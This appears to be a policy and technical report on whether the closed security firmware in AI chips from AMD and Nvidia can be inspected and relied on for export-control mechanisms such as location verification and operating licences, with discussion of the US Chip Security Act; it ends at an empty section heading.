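# Closed Security Firmware in AI Chips: Can It Be Inspected, and Can Governance Rely on It?

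## Security processors in AI chips and what governance would ask of them

An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic of machine learning at high speed. Most AI chips in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the US company Nvidia leads the market for them. Alongside thousands of arithmetic units, an AI chip contains several much smaller processors that manage the chip itself. One of these is a security processor, which checks firmware, protects keys and controls privileged settings. Firmware is software stored in or loaded into a device to run one of its built-in processors, below the operating system. The vendor, which designs the chip, writes and signs this firmware. The owner, the person or company that buys and operates the chip, usually receives only a binary file of machine instructions, without the source code that would let a programmer readily tell what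 the instructions do.

Vendors developed security processors for commercial reasons. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that Apple uses them to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and that Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The report also proposed using them for export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip once it has left the country. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The chips stayed in a local data centre long enough to fool inspectors, then went to China.

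A chip that could prove its location, or that stopped working without a permit, would make this harder. Such a feature is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a function of a chip or its firmware used to verify or enforce a rule about the chip's location or use.

### How a chip starts up

Details vary by product, but typically the security processor starts first when the server receives power, while the arithmetic units stay idle. It runs a short program from its boot ROM, a read-only memory. The factory builds this program into the chip's circuitry, so nobody can change it afterwards, either to attack it or to repair it.

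The program then reads a bank of one-time fuses, microscopic links that the factory can blow with a pulse of current. An intact fuse stands for a 0 and a blown one for a 1, and a blown fuse cannot be reset. The fuses typically hold the chip's identity number, the oldest firmware version the chip may accept, a secret unique to that chip, and a fingerprint of the vendor's public key.

That key belongs to a digital signature scheme. The vendor generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a firmware file *m*, the vendor computes a fingerprint H(*m*), a short number derived from the whole file that changes unrecognisably if even one bit changes. It then combines H(*m*) with the private key to produce a signature *s*. Anyone with the public key can test *s* against H(*m*), and the test succeeds only if the matching private key produced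 *s* for that fingerprint.

The boot ROM program now copies the first firmware file from a memory chip on the circuit board. It compares the public key that comes with the file against the fingerprint in the fuses, then checks the file's signature and version number. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) explains that without the version check, an owner could avoid a new restriction by reinstalling an older file, which has a valid signature but lacks the restriction. A counter that can only go up sets the minimum version to prevent this. If every check passes, the security processor runs the file, which loads and checks the next one, and so on until the chip is ready for the owner's programs. This procedure is called secure boot, and it halts if any check fails.

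The chain begins with the boot ROM program and the fuses. They form the root of trust, the first code and keys in the chip. No earlier stage tests them, and every later test depends on them.

The vendor keeps the private signing key and never gives it to the chip's owner. One reason is security. If owners could sign firmware, so could an intruder who had taken over an owner's machines, and a customer renting chips from a cloud company would have to trust that company about what firmware the chips were running. Another reason is that vendors sell some features separately. Through Intel On Demand, for example, customers buy licences to unlock functions already present in the chip.

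Governance adds a further reason to keep the signing key from the chip's owner, who could otherwise delete the rule the firmware enforces. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chip security has mostly aimed to protect users from outsiders, whereas a mechanism that polices the use of chips has to treat the user as a possible attacker. The firmware can still be public, because a signature prevents the owner from changing it but does not hide it. A vendor could publish every line of source code and still be the only party able to sign.

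Secure boot controls what the chip runs but doesn't let anyone outside the chip check what it is running. Attestation addresses this with a signed report from the chip, which gives its identity and the fingerprints of the firmware it has loaded. The security processor records the fingerprint of each file during start-up. A verifier, meaning whoever relies on the report, such as a regulator, a customer or another state, sends the chip a fresh random number so that the owner cannot pass off an old report as new. The chip signs this number and the recorded fingerprints with its own private key, which is separate from the vendor's signing key. In the arrangement Petrie describes, the vendor keeps a list of every chip's public key and can therefore tell which chip signed. The verifier then compares the fingerprints with reference measurements, the values it expects, which normally come from the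 vendor too.

### What the firmware would have to do

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the proposals into 20 mechanisms. Several, such as reading cloud companies' billing records or metering a building's electricity, need nothing from the chip, but four recurring ideas depend on it.

**Location verification.** A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the elapsed time *t*. Since no signal outruns light, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

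*d* ≤ *c* (*t* − *p*) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and *p* is the time the chip needs to compute its reply. If *p* is negligible, a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Each landmark yields a circle, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. This is often enough, because the regulator does not need an address. It needs to know that the chip is not in, say, China.

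An owner can delay a chip's reply, but this only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume the worst about any chip they cannot locate. Some methods make finer estimates by converting typical internet delays, which include detours and queues, into distances. These estimates are easier to fool, because an owner who rents a direct fibre line can make a distant chip look close. The hard limit set by the speed of light still holds in this case, provided the verifier has not overestimated the computing time *p*. Each millisecond of overestimate allows the chip to be another 150 kilometres away.

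The firmware must sign replies promptly and never reveal the private key. An owner who could read the key could load it into a decoy, leave the decoy in Malaysia to answer the landmarks, and move the real chip. The exporter or regulator therefore has to believe that the key exists in only one chip, and the owner has to believe that the reply carries a signature and nothing about the work the chip is doing.

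Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective and minimally intrusive, and think it could be in use within about a year. It gives little information while chips sit in crates or warehouses, so they would combine it with inspections. Inspections have weaknesses too. In a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, US prosecutors alleged that the conspirators shipped the real servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Such replicas could not have signed a challenge, because they did not work.

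Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of the stored key, which laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might extract. Their program makes parts of the GPU race to increment a counter, and the order of arrival differs from chip to chip. On 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, it identified the right one in 98.8 per cent of single attempts, and in every case when they took the better match of two runs. But each run lasts about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who found a way to make it one per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide more than 4,000 kilometres of distance. Tee and Happel present the work as a proof of concept and list this kind of speed-up among the attacks still to rule out.

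**Operating licences.** Here the chip works only while it holds a valid permit. Petrie gives the most concrete firmware design, under the name offline licensing, since the chip needs no permanent connection to the regulator. A licence is a small file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a serial number, and the regulator signs it with a private key of its own. After secure boot the firmware looks for a licence and checks four things:

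- the licence names this chip;
- its serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used;
- the allowance makes sense (it is not negative, for instance);
- the signature matches the regulator's public key.

The firmware then records the licence as used and counts down its cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence. Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 cycles, which last about a week of continuous running at a clock rate of 1.5 to 2 gigahertz.

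The hard part is protecting the record of used licences, because an owner who can restore the memory to an earlier state can reuse one licence indefinitely. Petrie would record each licence by blowing a fuse, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses available. With a hundred fuses, one-week licences would run out in under two years. Each licence would therefore have to last longer, which would let a diverted chip run for longer before it stopped.

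The regulator must believe that the firmware really does count and halt, and that no one else can issue licences. In Petrie's version, the regulator's public key sits inside the firmware file, where the vendor's signature protects it. The vendor, or a thief with the vendor's key, could therefore sign a version that replaces the regulator's key or omits the licence check. Petrie notes that a dishonest employee could do the same. O'Gara and colleagues suggest storing the licence issuer's key in memory that nobody can modify. This would prevent anyone from replacing the key, but new firmware could still skip the check.

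**Remote off-switches.** An expired licence already works as an off-switch, but other versions act faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that deactivates or limits a chip when it enters an unauthorised area (a rule called a geofence), shows signs of tampering or fails to confirm its authorised status. In each case, the firmware must detect a condition or recognise a genuine command, then cut off the arithmetic units in a way the owner cannot undo.

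Ansari describes one design that moves this job out of firmware and into fixed circuitry. Thousands of small blocks spread across the chip would each check licences independently and be able to break the part of the chip they control. At under 40,000 transistors a block, 10,000 blocks would take up less than one per cent of an Nvidia H100. The design would need a new chip, and Ansari classes it as requiring research and development. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since whoever controls the switch gains leverage over every country that uses the chips. Chip owners and their governments would have to believe that only the agreed authority can operate the switch and that it will do so only for the agreed reasons.

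**Usage reporting.** The firmware would count work, such as arithmetic operations or data sent between chips, and sign the totals. In an extended version, it would also save fingerprints of the AI model at intervals during training, so that inspectors can later check a developer's account of how it trained the model. The regulator has to trust that the count is complete, and the developer has to trust that the report does not reveal the model or its training data. Existing chips already contain counters for many of these quantities, but their designers meant them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an owner who wants to cheat, because firmware interfaces expose them.

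Some proposals would also limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, to keep exported chips out of very large training clusters. They raise the same problem in a network of chips, where it is harder because no single chip has information about the whole network.

### The Chip Security Act

Location verification is the idea that has come closest to becoming law. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of eight members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require makers of AI chips to equip them with location-verification technology before exporting them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but the House Foreign Affairs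 Committee approved it unanimously that month. The Congressional Budget Office, in its cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), dates the approval to 26 March and estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, would need ten more staff for the work. With so few people, the government would probably leave much of the checking to vendors, exporters and auditors.

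The bill had by then become broader than its first descriptions suggest. A detailed version is in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a text of 28 June that Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered as an addition to the annual defence bill. It defines a "chip security mechanism" as a mechanism enabled by software, firmware or hardware, or a physical security measure, and gives four kinds of example:

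- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements, by a US-headquartered company or another entity that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks by signal delay, through a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

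The "attestations" in the text are statements that people make on a company's behalf, not the signed reports that chips produce. A vendor could therefore comply without new firmware if the Secretary accepted audits or declarations.

Within a year of enactment, the Secretary would have to require such a mechanism for AI data centre chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. The June text ties the requirement to recommendations that the Secretary must first send to Congress. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applied the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable". The June wording therefore gives the department more say over how much to require.

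Three limits in the June text bear directly on firmware. The text does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions ("such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism"), mechanisms that meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity, or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. These clauses do not ban such requirements, and another clause preserves the Secretary's existing enforcement powers. In practice, they still favour code, because if location checks must run on chips that vendors already make, vendors will have to deliver them as software or firmware.

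The text would also require the Secretary to assess possible stronger mechanisms two years after enactment and annually for the next three years. The assessments would include how easily someone could tamper with the mechanisms, what large-scale circumvention would cost and whether they would introduce new vulnerabilities. The Secretary could demand information about the mechanisms from a chip's designer to keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it. The text gives neither the chip's owner nor the government of the country where it operates a right to read the firmware.

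Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the Act to the final defence bill, Eastland reported in *Business Standard* on 4 December 2026, citing people familiar with the talks. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December, and the Act and two related bills had changed little. Negotiators had not yet released the text, so it is uncertain whether the June limits survive in the same words. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to run its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

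Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act covers only tracking. According to Infobae, Foster will introduce a stricter proposal in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before going online. Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately conceded that the company could implement the Act's tracking safeguards. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) gives their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

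A licensing law would give the firmware much more power than it has under the Act, because the same small processor would control whether a data centre in another country could run at all. Under the Act, a faulty or dishonest location check produces a wrong answer, but an inspector can still visit the building. In both cases, a private company writes and signs the code and normally keeps the source to itself, so regulators, owners and foreign governments have to rely on code they usually cannot read.

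## What it means for firmware to be inspectable

Calling firmware inspectable means little without saying who can examine it and what they can examine. For example, a company in Malaysia whose chips answer location checks may want to be sure that the replies leak nothing about its work. The vendor could offer a manual, a binary file, the source code or a laboratory's report. The company would learn something different from each, and none would be enough alone.

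How inspectable firmware is depends on six questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next. Has the vendor documented the function? Can the inspector read the binary? Can the inspector read the source? Does the source compile to that binary? Did the chip load that binary? Does the hardware execute it as written?

Much of the evidence comes from studies of AMD's security processor, which outsiders have examined for years. It is a small Arm core inside AMD's EPYC server processors, which are general-purpose chips, not AI chips. Among other things, it protects encrypted virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that a cloud company rents to a customer, usually on a server that several customers share. The cloud company's control program, the hypervisor, can normally read everything inside the virtual machine. AMD's scheme, SEV-SNP, encrypts the virtual machine's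 memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.

### From the manual to the silicon

A manual covers only what the vendor chose to put in it. AMD publishes a specification of the commands its security processor accepts, but *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) reports at least two memory states, observed on real machines, that the specification omits. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) notes that AMD has published nothing about how its chips protect the secret from which they derive their attestation keys.

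An inspector may be able to read a binary that the vendor never documented. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) describes how researchers found AMD's security firmware in an undocumented area of the update files for EPYC servers, worked out its proprietary filing system and extracted every component. A vendor can also publish a specification for firmware that an inspector cannot read. By the time of *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), AMD had encrypted the security processor's operating system and its SEV firmware on Zen 3 servers. An owner had the file and a public specification, but could not read the instructions without breaking the encryption, as researchers did for that paper.

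Source code keeps the names and comments that help people read it, but the chip runs machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. The vendor may have compiled something other than the source it published. An inspector can check by compiling the published source and comparing the result with the shipped file. This requires the vendor to provide a reproducible build, a process that lets anyone compile the same source into an identical binary. Otherwise, a different compiler version or setting can produce a different file even if the vendor published the source it used. The hosting company VPSBG provides a reproducible build for the start-up firmware of some of its virtual machines because it considers publishing the binary alone insufficient.

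Even a perfect match only covers the file the inspector examined, and the chip may have loaded another version with an equally valid signature. Attestation is meant to settle this by having the chip report a fingerprint of what it loaded, but a fingerprint only identifies a file. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the measurement of customers' software as "identity, not behavior", and the point applies to firmware too. The chip will report a program's fingerprint accurately even if the program contains a backdoor, a hidden function added to gain access without the owner's consent.

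Finally, the chip may not do what the program tells it to. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) examines the network that carries data between the parts of an AMD processor. According to AMD's documentation, when the security processor writes to main memory, the network should follow the routing rules for memory. In practice, the chip first applied a separate set of rules, meant for peripheral devices, which the motherboard's start-up code could alter. An attacker could therefore stop the security processor's writes from reaching memory by diverting them. AMD's bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, attributes the flaw to the security firmware's failure to verify a lock. But someone who read that firmware with only the documentation as a guide would have had little reason to think the check was needed.

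### Who may look

Whether firmware is inspectable can depend on who the inspector is. The inspector might be the vendor, a laboratory the vendor hires, one government, the chip's owner, a rival state, or anyone at all. In 2022, for instance, AMD gave a team at Google access to its security processor's source code and to sample chips. The team found 19 issues, which AMD fixed (Forshaw, 2022). AMD's ordinary customers could not read that source code at the time.

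Some parties can also inspect firmware without the vendor's permission, so secrecy may keep out a chip's owner more effectively than a rival. Researchers decrypted the Zen 3 firmware without AMD giving them a readable copy. A state with a good laboratory may be able to do the same with an AI chip, but a small cloud company that owns thousands of them cannot.

Inspectors also look for different things. A vendor's engineers mostly look for mistakes, and a hired laboratory answers the questions in its contract. A rival state would look for functions that could harm it, and might keep any flaw it found for its own use. Publishing firmware carries that risk, but it also gives everyone else a chance to find the flaw first.

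### AMD's source release

In August 2023 AMD published source code for the SEV firmware, the program that manages its encrypted virtual machines. The repository (AMD, 2023) contains more than a hundred source files, all from a single folder. According to an accompanying note, the corresponding binary is version 1.55.25 of the firmware for Genoa, AMD's Zen 4 generation of servers.

Outsiders cannot rebuild the shipped binary from AMD's public source. The repository has no build files, and the code refers to at least two files, common_utilities.h and sev_status.h, that are missing. Schlüter and Shinde could not work out from the source where the firmware keeps a particular setting in memory, because some sizes were missing and they did not know AMD's compiler settings. They had to find the position by experiment. Outsiders therefore have to take AMD's word that the source corresponds to version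 1.55.25. By February 2025, Schlüter and Shinde's newest test machine was running version 1.55.44, 19 updates later, but the public source was still the one for 1.55.25.

Most of the layers around this program also stayed closed. Shen and Qin divide the trusted code on Milan, the generation before Genoa, into four:

- the boot ROM program;
- a bootloader, which keeps full privileges on the security processor after start-up and which other researchers call its operating system;
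- the SEV firmware, which runs with fewer privileges;
- the microcode, which controls how the main cores carry out certain instructions.

AMD's release covers only the SEV firmware, which calls the privileged code beneath it to perform sensitive operations. A reader of the source can see these calls but not how the closed code handles them.

This gap mattered in *RMPocalypse*. SEV-SNP keeps a table in main memory that records the owner of each page, and its protection fails if the hypervisor can rewrite that table. According to the published source, the security processor raises two barriers while it sets up the table, one at the memory controller and one at the main cores. Schlüter and Shinde tested both on a real machine. The barrier at the memory controller worked, but the one at the cores was absent or inactive, which let them corrupt the table, forge an attestation report and read a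 protected virtual machine's memory.

The researchers could not establish why the barrier was missing. The SEV firmware calls the operating system beneath it to raise the barrier, and AMD has not published that operating system. The fault could lie in the operating system, in the hardware, or in some difference between the published SEV firmware and the version that was running. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability, which the researchers confirmed on three generations of its processors. AMD had all the source code, so access alone was evidently not enough to prevent the flaw.

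The release was still useful. In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) built a mathematical model of the security processor's commands and proved that most of the critical security properties hold in it. They consulted the available code where the specification was unclear. Schlüter and Shinde learned from the source which barriers to test, and thanked AMD for publishing it. For *FABRICKED*, Schlüter and colleagues also considered Intel's processors, but found the analysis infeasible because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. They studied AMD's processors instead, for which they had documents, some open code and binaries they could analyse. A count of published flaws can therefore make the more open vendor look less secure.

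### Open source, security and replacement

AMD's SEV firmware is usually described as source-available, because its published code comes with more restrictions than open-source software, which anyone may use, change and share for any purpose. AMD's licence allows people to copy and modify the code to evaluate it for use with AMD hardware, and to distribute it for use with that hardware only. It forbids using the code to develop patentable inventions. AboutCode's licence database lists the *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) Firmware License* as "Free Restricted". Phoronix, a Linux news site, headlined the release *AMD publishes SEV firmware as open source*, and a reader objected to that description in its forum.

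These restrictions hinder an inspector fairly little, because finding a flaw requires permission to read and test the code, but not to build products from it. Even a vendor that releases its source code under the most permissive licence could ship firmware that doesn't match that source.

Inspectable firmware is also not necessarily secure. The *RMPocalypse* attack succeeded against chips whose firmware source had been partly public for well over a year. Publication gives people a chance to find flaws, but somebody still has to find and fix them. Closed firmware might have no flaws, but outsiders would have little basis for believing so.

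An owner may be able to read firmware without being able to replace it. 3mdeb's *AMD PSP blob analysis on Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 Turin system* (2025) describes work to adapt coreboot, an open-source replacement for a computer's start-up firmware, to a recent AMD server board. The engineers still had to extract AMD's security-processor binaries from the board maker's firmware and include them. The security processor accepts only firmware signed by AMD, so an owner who edited the published SEV source and managed to compile it still could not run the result on an ordinary chip.

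An AI chip vendor could go much further than AMD's release by publishing all the source with a reproducible build, but still make the chip run only builds that the vendor has signed. The Malaysian company could then compile the code, confirm that the result matches the signed file and read exactly what goes into a location reply. If the reply contained something extra, the company could prove it publicly and refuse to buy more chips, but it could not remove the function.

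That limit suits a regulator because it also protects the location check. The owner's remaining worry is that the vendor could later sign a special build for one customer's chips without changing the public source. That customer would notice only by checking what its own chips had loaded.

### Secret code and secret keys

Cryptographers have a standard reply to a vendor who objects that publishing firmware would help attackers. It goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer whose 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second, as translated in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle/Citable Version*, is that the method "must not need to be kept secret" and should cause no problems if it falls into enemy hands. The secrecy belongs in the key, because an army can replace a stolen key quickly but needs far longer to replace a cipher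 that every unit has learned to use.

The vendor's private signing key and the chip's own attestation key must stay secret even if the firmware is fully open, but the chip's security should not depend on keeping the code secret. AMD, for example, encrypts firmware on its Milan chips. Shen and Qin found that the key at the root of the decryption process is in the boot ROM, so presumably every chip of that model contains the same one. Someone who extracts that key can read the firmware but does not get AMD's signing key.

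Under this principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the method, but they don't have to publish it. A vendor can follow the principle and still withhold its source code for commercial reasons, and secret code is not in itself evidence of a backdoor. But the principle undercuts the claim that firmware is safe only while nobody can read it, because such firmware is already badly designed.

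Kerckhoffs also had an outside enemy in mind, whereas the owner of an AI chip may be worried about its designer. A chip could satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle by withstanding every attacker who had read its code, and still contain an undisclosed off-switch secured by a key that only the vendor holds. The owner's case for reading the code therefore has to rest on the need to know what the chip can do.

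Firmware can be inspectable without being published, however. Citizendium notes that auditors need the full details of a system but the public does not. Suppose one trusted laboratory has read all of a chip's code and nobody else is allowed to. The laboratory can inspect the firmware, but everyone else has to rely on its report. A regulator who has worked with the laboratory before might reasonably accept that. The Malaysian company would want to know who paid for the review and what the contract left out. A rival state would probably give the report little weight if the exporting government had chosen the laboratory, though it might accept a report from a laboratory it had chosen itself.

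The report would also soon be out of date. If the vendor updated its firmware as often as AMD did between the source release and early 2025, the laboratory would have to check a new version about once a month.

The six questions therefore apply to one piece of firmware, one version and one inspector at a time.

| Question | What would support a yes | What a yes leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Has the vendor documented the function? | A specification that describes it | Functions the vendor left out |
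| Can the inspector read the binary? | An unencrypted copy of the file | Functions that are hard to recognise in machine instructions |
| Can the inspector read the source? | Complete source, including the layers beneath | Whether the vendor compiled something else |
| Does the source produce that binary? | A reproducible build that matches the shipped file | Which file a particular chip is running |
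| Did the chip load that binary? | An attestation report the inspector has reason to believe | Whether the hardware behaves as documented |
| Does the silicon obey it? | Tests on the physical chip | Behaviour that nobody tested |

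## What is known about the security firmware in Nvidia's data centre GPUs

Most governance proposals concern Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia has disclosed less about their security firmware than AMD has about the firmware in its server processors. Nvidia publishes source code for its Linux drivers, the software through which a server's main processor controls the GPU. It does not publish source code for most of the firmware inside the GPU, or a full specification of the processors that run it, so researchers learn about the firmware mainly by observing what the drivers send to it and what it sends back.

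Nvidia's recent data centre chips include the Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations, from oldest to newest. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips.

### From Falcon to RISC-V

Nvidia originally ran its security firmware on Falcons, small controllers of its own design. A GPU may contain several of them, which also start the chip and manage its power. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes three levels of privilege for their firmware:

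- Heavy-secure firmware can reach almost everything on the chip. The Falcon's boot ROM checks its signature before running it.
- Light-secure firmware has fewer privileges, and heavy-secure firmware normally has to check and load it.
- Non-secure firmware has the fewest privileges.

These levels restrict the server's owner as well as intruders. An owner with full control of Linux can give a Falcon a heavy-secure file to run but cannot do the same work from the main processor. For example, only heavy-secure firmware can set up a certain write-protected region of the GPU's memory.

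Nvidia introduced some of these restrictions with Maxwell, a much earlier generation. In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, Ritger (2014), an Nvidia employee, told developers of the open-source Nouveau driver that only firmware signed by Nvidia would be able to use certain functions. Ritger called the restricted set "pretty small" but expected it to grow, and suspected that the decision would be unpopular.

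In 2016 Nvidia began replacing Falcon with processors based on RISC-V, an instruction set that any company may use. Two Nvidia employees, Adam Zabrocki and Marko Mitic, described the change in *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Each chipset now contains 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, and Nvidia shipped its billionth core in 2024. The change helps inspectors because standard RISC-V instructions are publicly documented and ordinary analysis tools can translate them. However, Nvidia has added its own extensions, and inspecting the whole chip would mean accounting for the firmware on every core.

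### The processors that control the chip

Three of these processors matter most for security on Hopper. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the GPU's internal root of trust and starts before the rest of the chip's firmware. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU and manages its resources. It runs GSP-RM, a large program that exchanges commands with the driver. SEC2, short for Secure Processor, mainly serves confidential computing, which extends the protection of an encrypted virtual machine to the GPU. SEC2 decrypts incoming data, checks signed commands and wipes memory before another customer can use it.

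Nvidia has made conflicting public statements about which processor does what. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100 by IBM Research and Ohio State University, compares several of them. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia said the FSP turns on confidential computing and performs attestation, but its patents describe SEC2 doing both. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, an Nvidia engineer said instead that a compartment of the GSP's firmware signs the attestation message.

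Gu and colleagues suggest that Nvidia moved functions between processors as the design evolved. They argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because a customer has to trust both. An inspector, however, needs to know which processor's firmware to read.

Nvidia does not always provide details when asked. In *About CE and SEC2*, another thread on the forum, a user asked how SEC2 and the GPU's copy engines work together in confidential computing. Nvidia replied, "Unfortunately, we do not document these further", but linked to a white paper and offered to try to add specifics if the user needed them.

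### Starting a Hopper or Blackwell GPU

The clearest public account of start-up is the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, which entered the development version of Linux in June 2026. Gu and colleagues and the forum thread add some detail. Together they give this sequence:

1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip starts first. It reads the FSP's firmware from flash memory on the board and checks that it is authentic.
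2. The FSP starts from its own boot ROM, independently of the server's main processor, and authenticates the same firmware again.
3. The Linux driver loads and waits until the FSP has finished its own secure boot.
4. The driver puts two firmware files in the server's ordinary memory. One is GSP-RM, and the other is a loader called the FMC.
5. The driver sends the FSP a "chain of trust" message. It contains the FMC's address in memory, a fingerprint of the file, a public key and a signature.
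6. The FSP copies the FMC, checks its signature and starts it.
7. The FMC copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it on the GSP.
8. The GSP starts SEC2.

The driver only delivers the FMC. An owner can edit the driver's source code, but if the owner alters the FMC in transit, the signature check in step 6 should fail.

The kernel documentation doesn't explain how the FSP confirms that the public key used in that check is genuine. The key arrives in the same message as the file, so the FSP presumably first compares it with a fingerprint fixed in the chip, as in an ordinary secure boot. Otherwise, owners could pass the check by signing a file themselves and sending their own key with it.

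Other details are uncertain too. FMC stands for "First Mutable Code" (the first code that Nvidia can change after making the chip) according to Gu and colleagues, but for "Falcon Microcontroller" according to the Linux kernel documentation. The evidence for step 8 is the forum answer, because the hand-over happens inside the GPU and cannot be seen from the driver. According to the kernel documentation, SEC2 is not involved in starting GSP-RM on these chips, but Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell.

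### What changed since Ampere

On an Ampere GPU, the driver has to coordinate several stages itself. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, a heavy-secure program called FWSEC runs on the GSP after a reset. It is stored on a memory chip on the board, along with the GPU's basic start-up code. FWSEC checks and starts firmware on other controllers, such as the one that manages power, and clears the GPU's memory. The driver then runs FWSEC again to set up the write-protected region.

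Next, the driver gives SEC2 another heavy-secure program, called Booter. SEC2's boot ROM checks Booter's signature, and Booter checks GSP-RM and starts it on the GSP. SEC2 still needs its everyday firmware, but by this point neither the main processor nor GSP-RM has the privilege to load it. The GSP therefore pauses GSP-RM, runs a heavy-secure program that loads SEC2's firmware, and then resumes GSP-RM.

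The sequence can confuse even people who work on it. Courbot, an Nvidia engineer reviewing a summary of the Ampere sequence for inclusion in Linux, initially misunderstood which processor's boot ROM the summary referred to (Courbot, 2026, *gpu: nova-core: add FSP and PRC protocol documentation*).

Hopper's design makes drivers simpler to write, but outsiders can see less of how it works. Ampere's driver had to start and coordinate the stages, so outsiders could learn much of their order from its source code. On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver sends one message and receives a success or error code, and closed firmware handles the steps in between. Ada counts as the same generation as Hopper, but an exchange in Tabi (2026), *gpu: nova-core: don't declare booter firmware for FSP chipsets*, confirms that it does not use the FSP.

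Nvidia staff wrote much of this documentation, but it is a guide for driver developers, not a specification of the firmware. Fernandes (2025), in *Documentation: gpu: nova-core: Document basics of the Falcon*, took everything on the Falcon page from public sources, such as existing open-source drivers. The documentation is therefore good evidence of what a driver sends to the firmware, but much weaker evidence of what the firmware does next.

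### Settings that change the chip's behaviour

The FSP also controls a set of configuration options that Nvidia calls knobs. Software can read or change them through a system called Product Reconfiguration Control, without installing new firmware. Each knob has an identifying number, an active value that applies until the next start, and a persistent value that is stored in a memory called the InfoROM and takes effect at later starts.

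The Linux kernel documentation gives four examples of knobs, or configurable settings: memory error correction, confidential computing, sharing one GPU among several virtual machines, and the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. It does not list all the knobs or explain who may change each one.

Some settings have no public name in Nvidia's release notes. The notes for *gpu-admin-tools*, Nvidia's utilities for GPU administrators, refer to one setting only as "knob 34". The tool used to change it on newer chips when switching on confidential computing, until a 2025 release removed that step because it was unnecessary on those chips. Since May 2026 the tool has also let an administrator write a value directly to a knob by giving its number. An outsider can therefore try to change a setting without knowing what it does, although the FSP may reject the attempt.

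Two GPUs with identical firmware can thus behave differently, so an inspector who has read the firmware still has to check how each chip is set. Some governance proposals need settings similar to these knobs. For example, a limit on high-speed connections between exported chips might be implemented as a persistent NVLink setting. The firmware would have to prevent the owner's administrator from changing it back.

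### What outsiders can read

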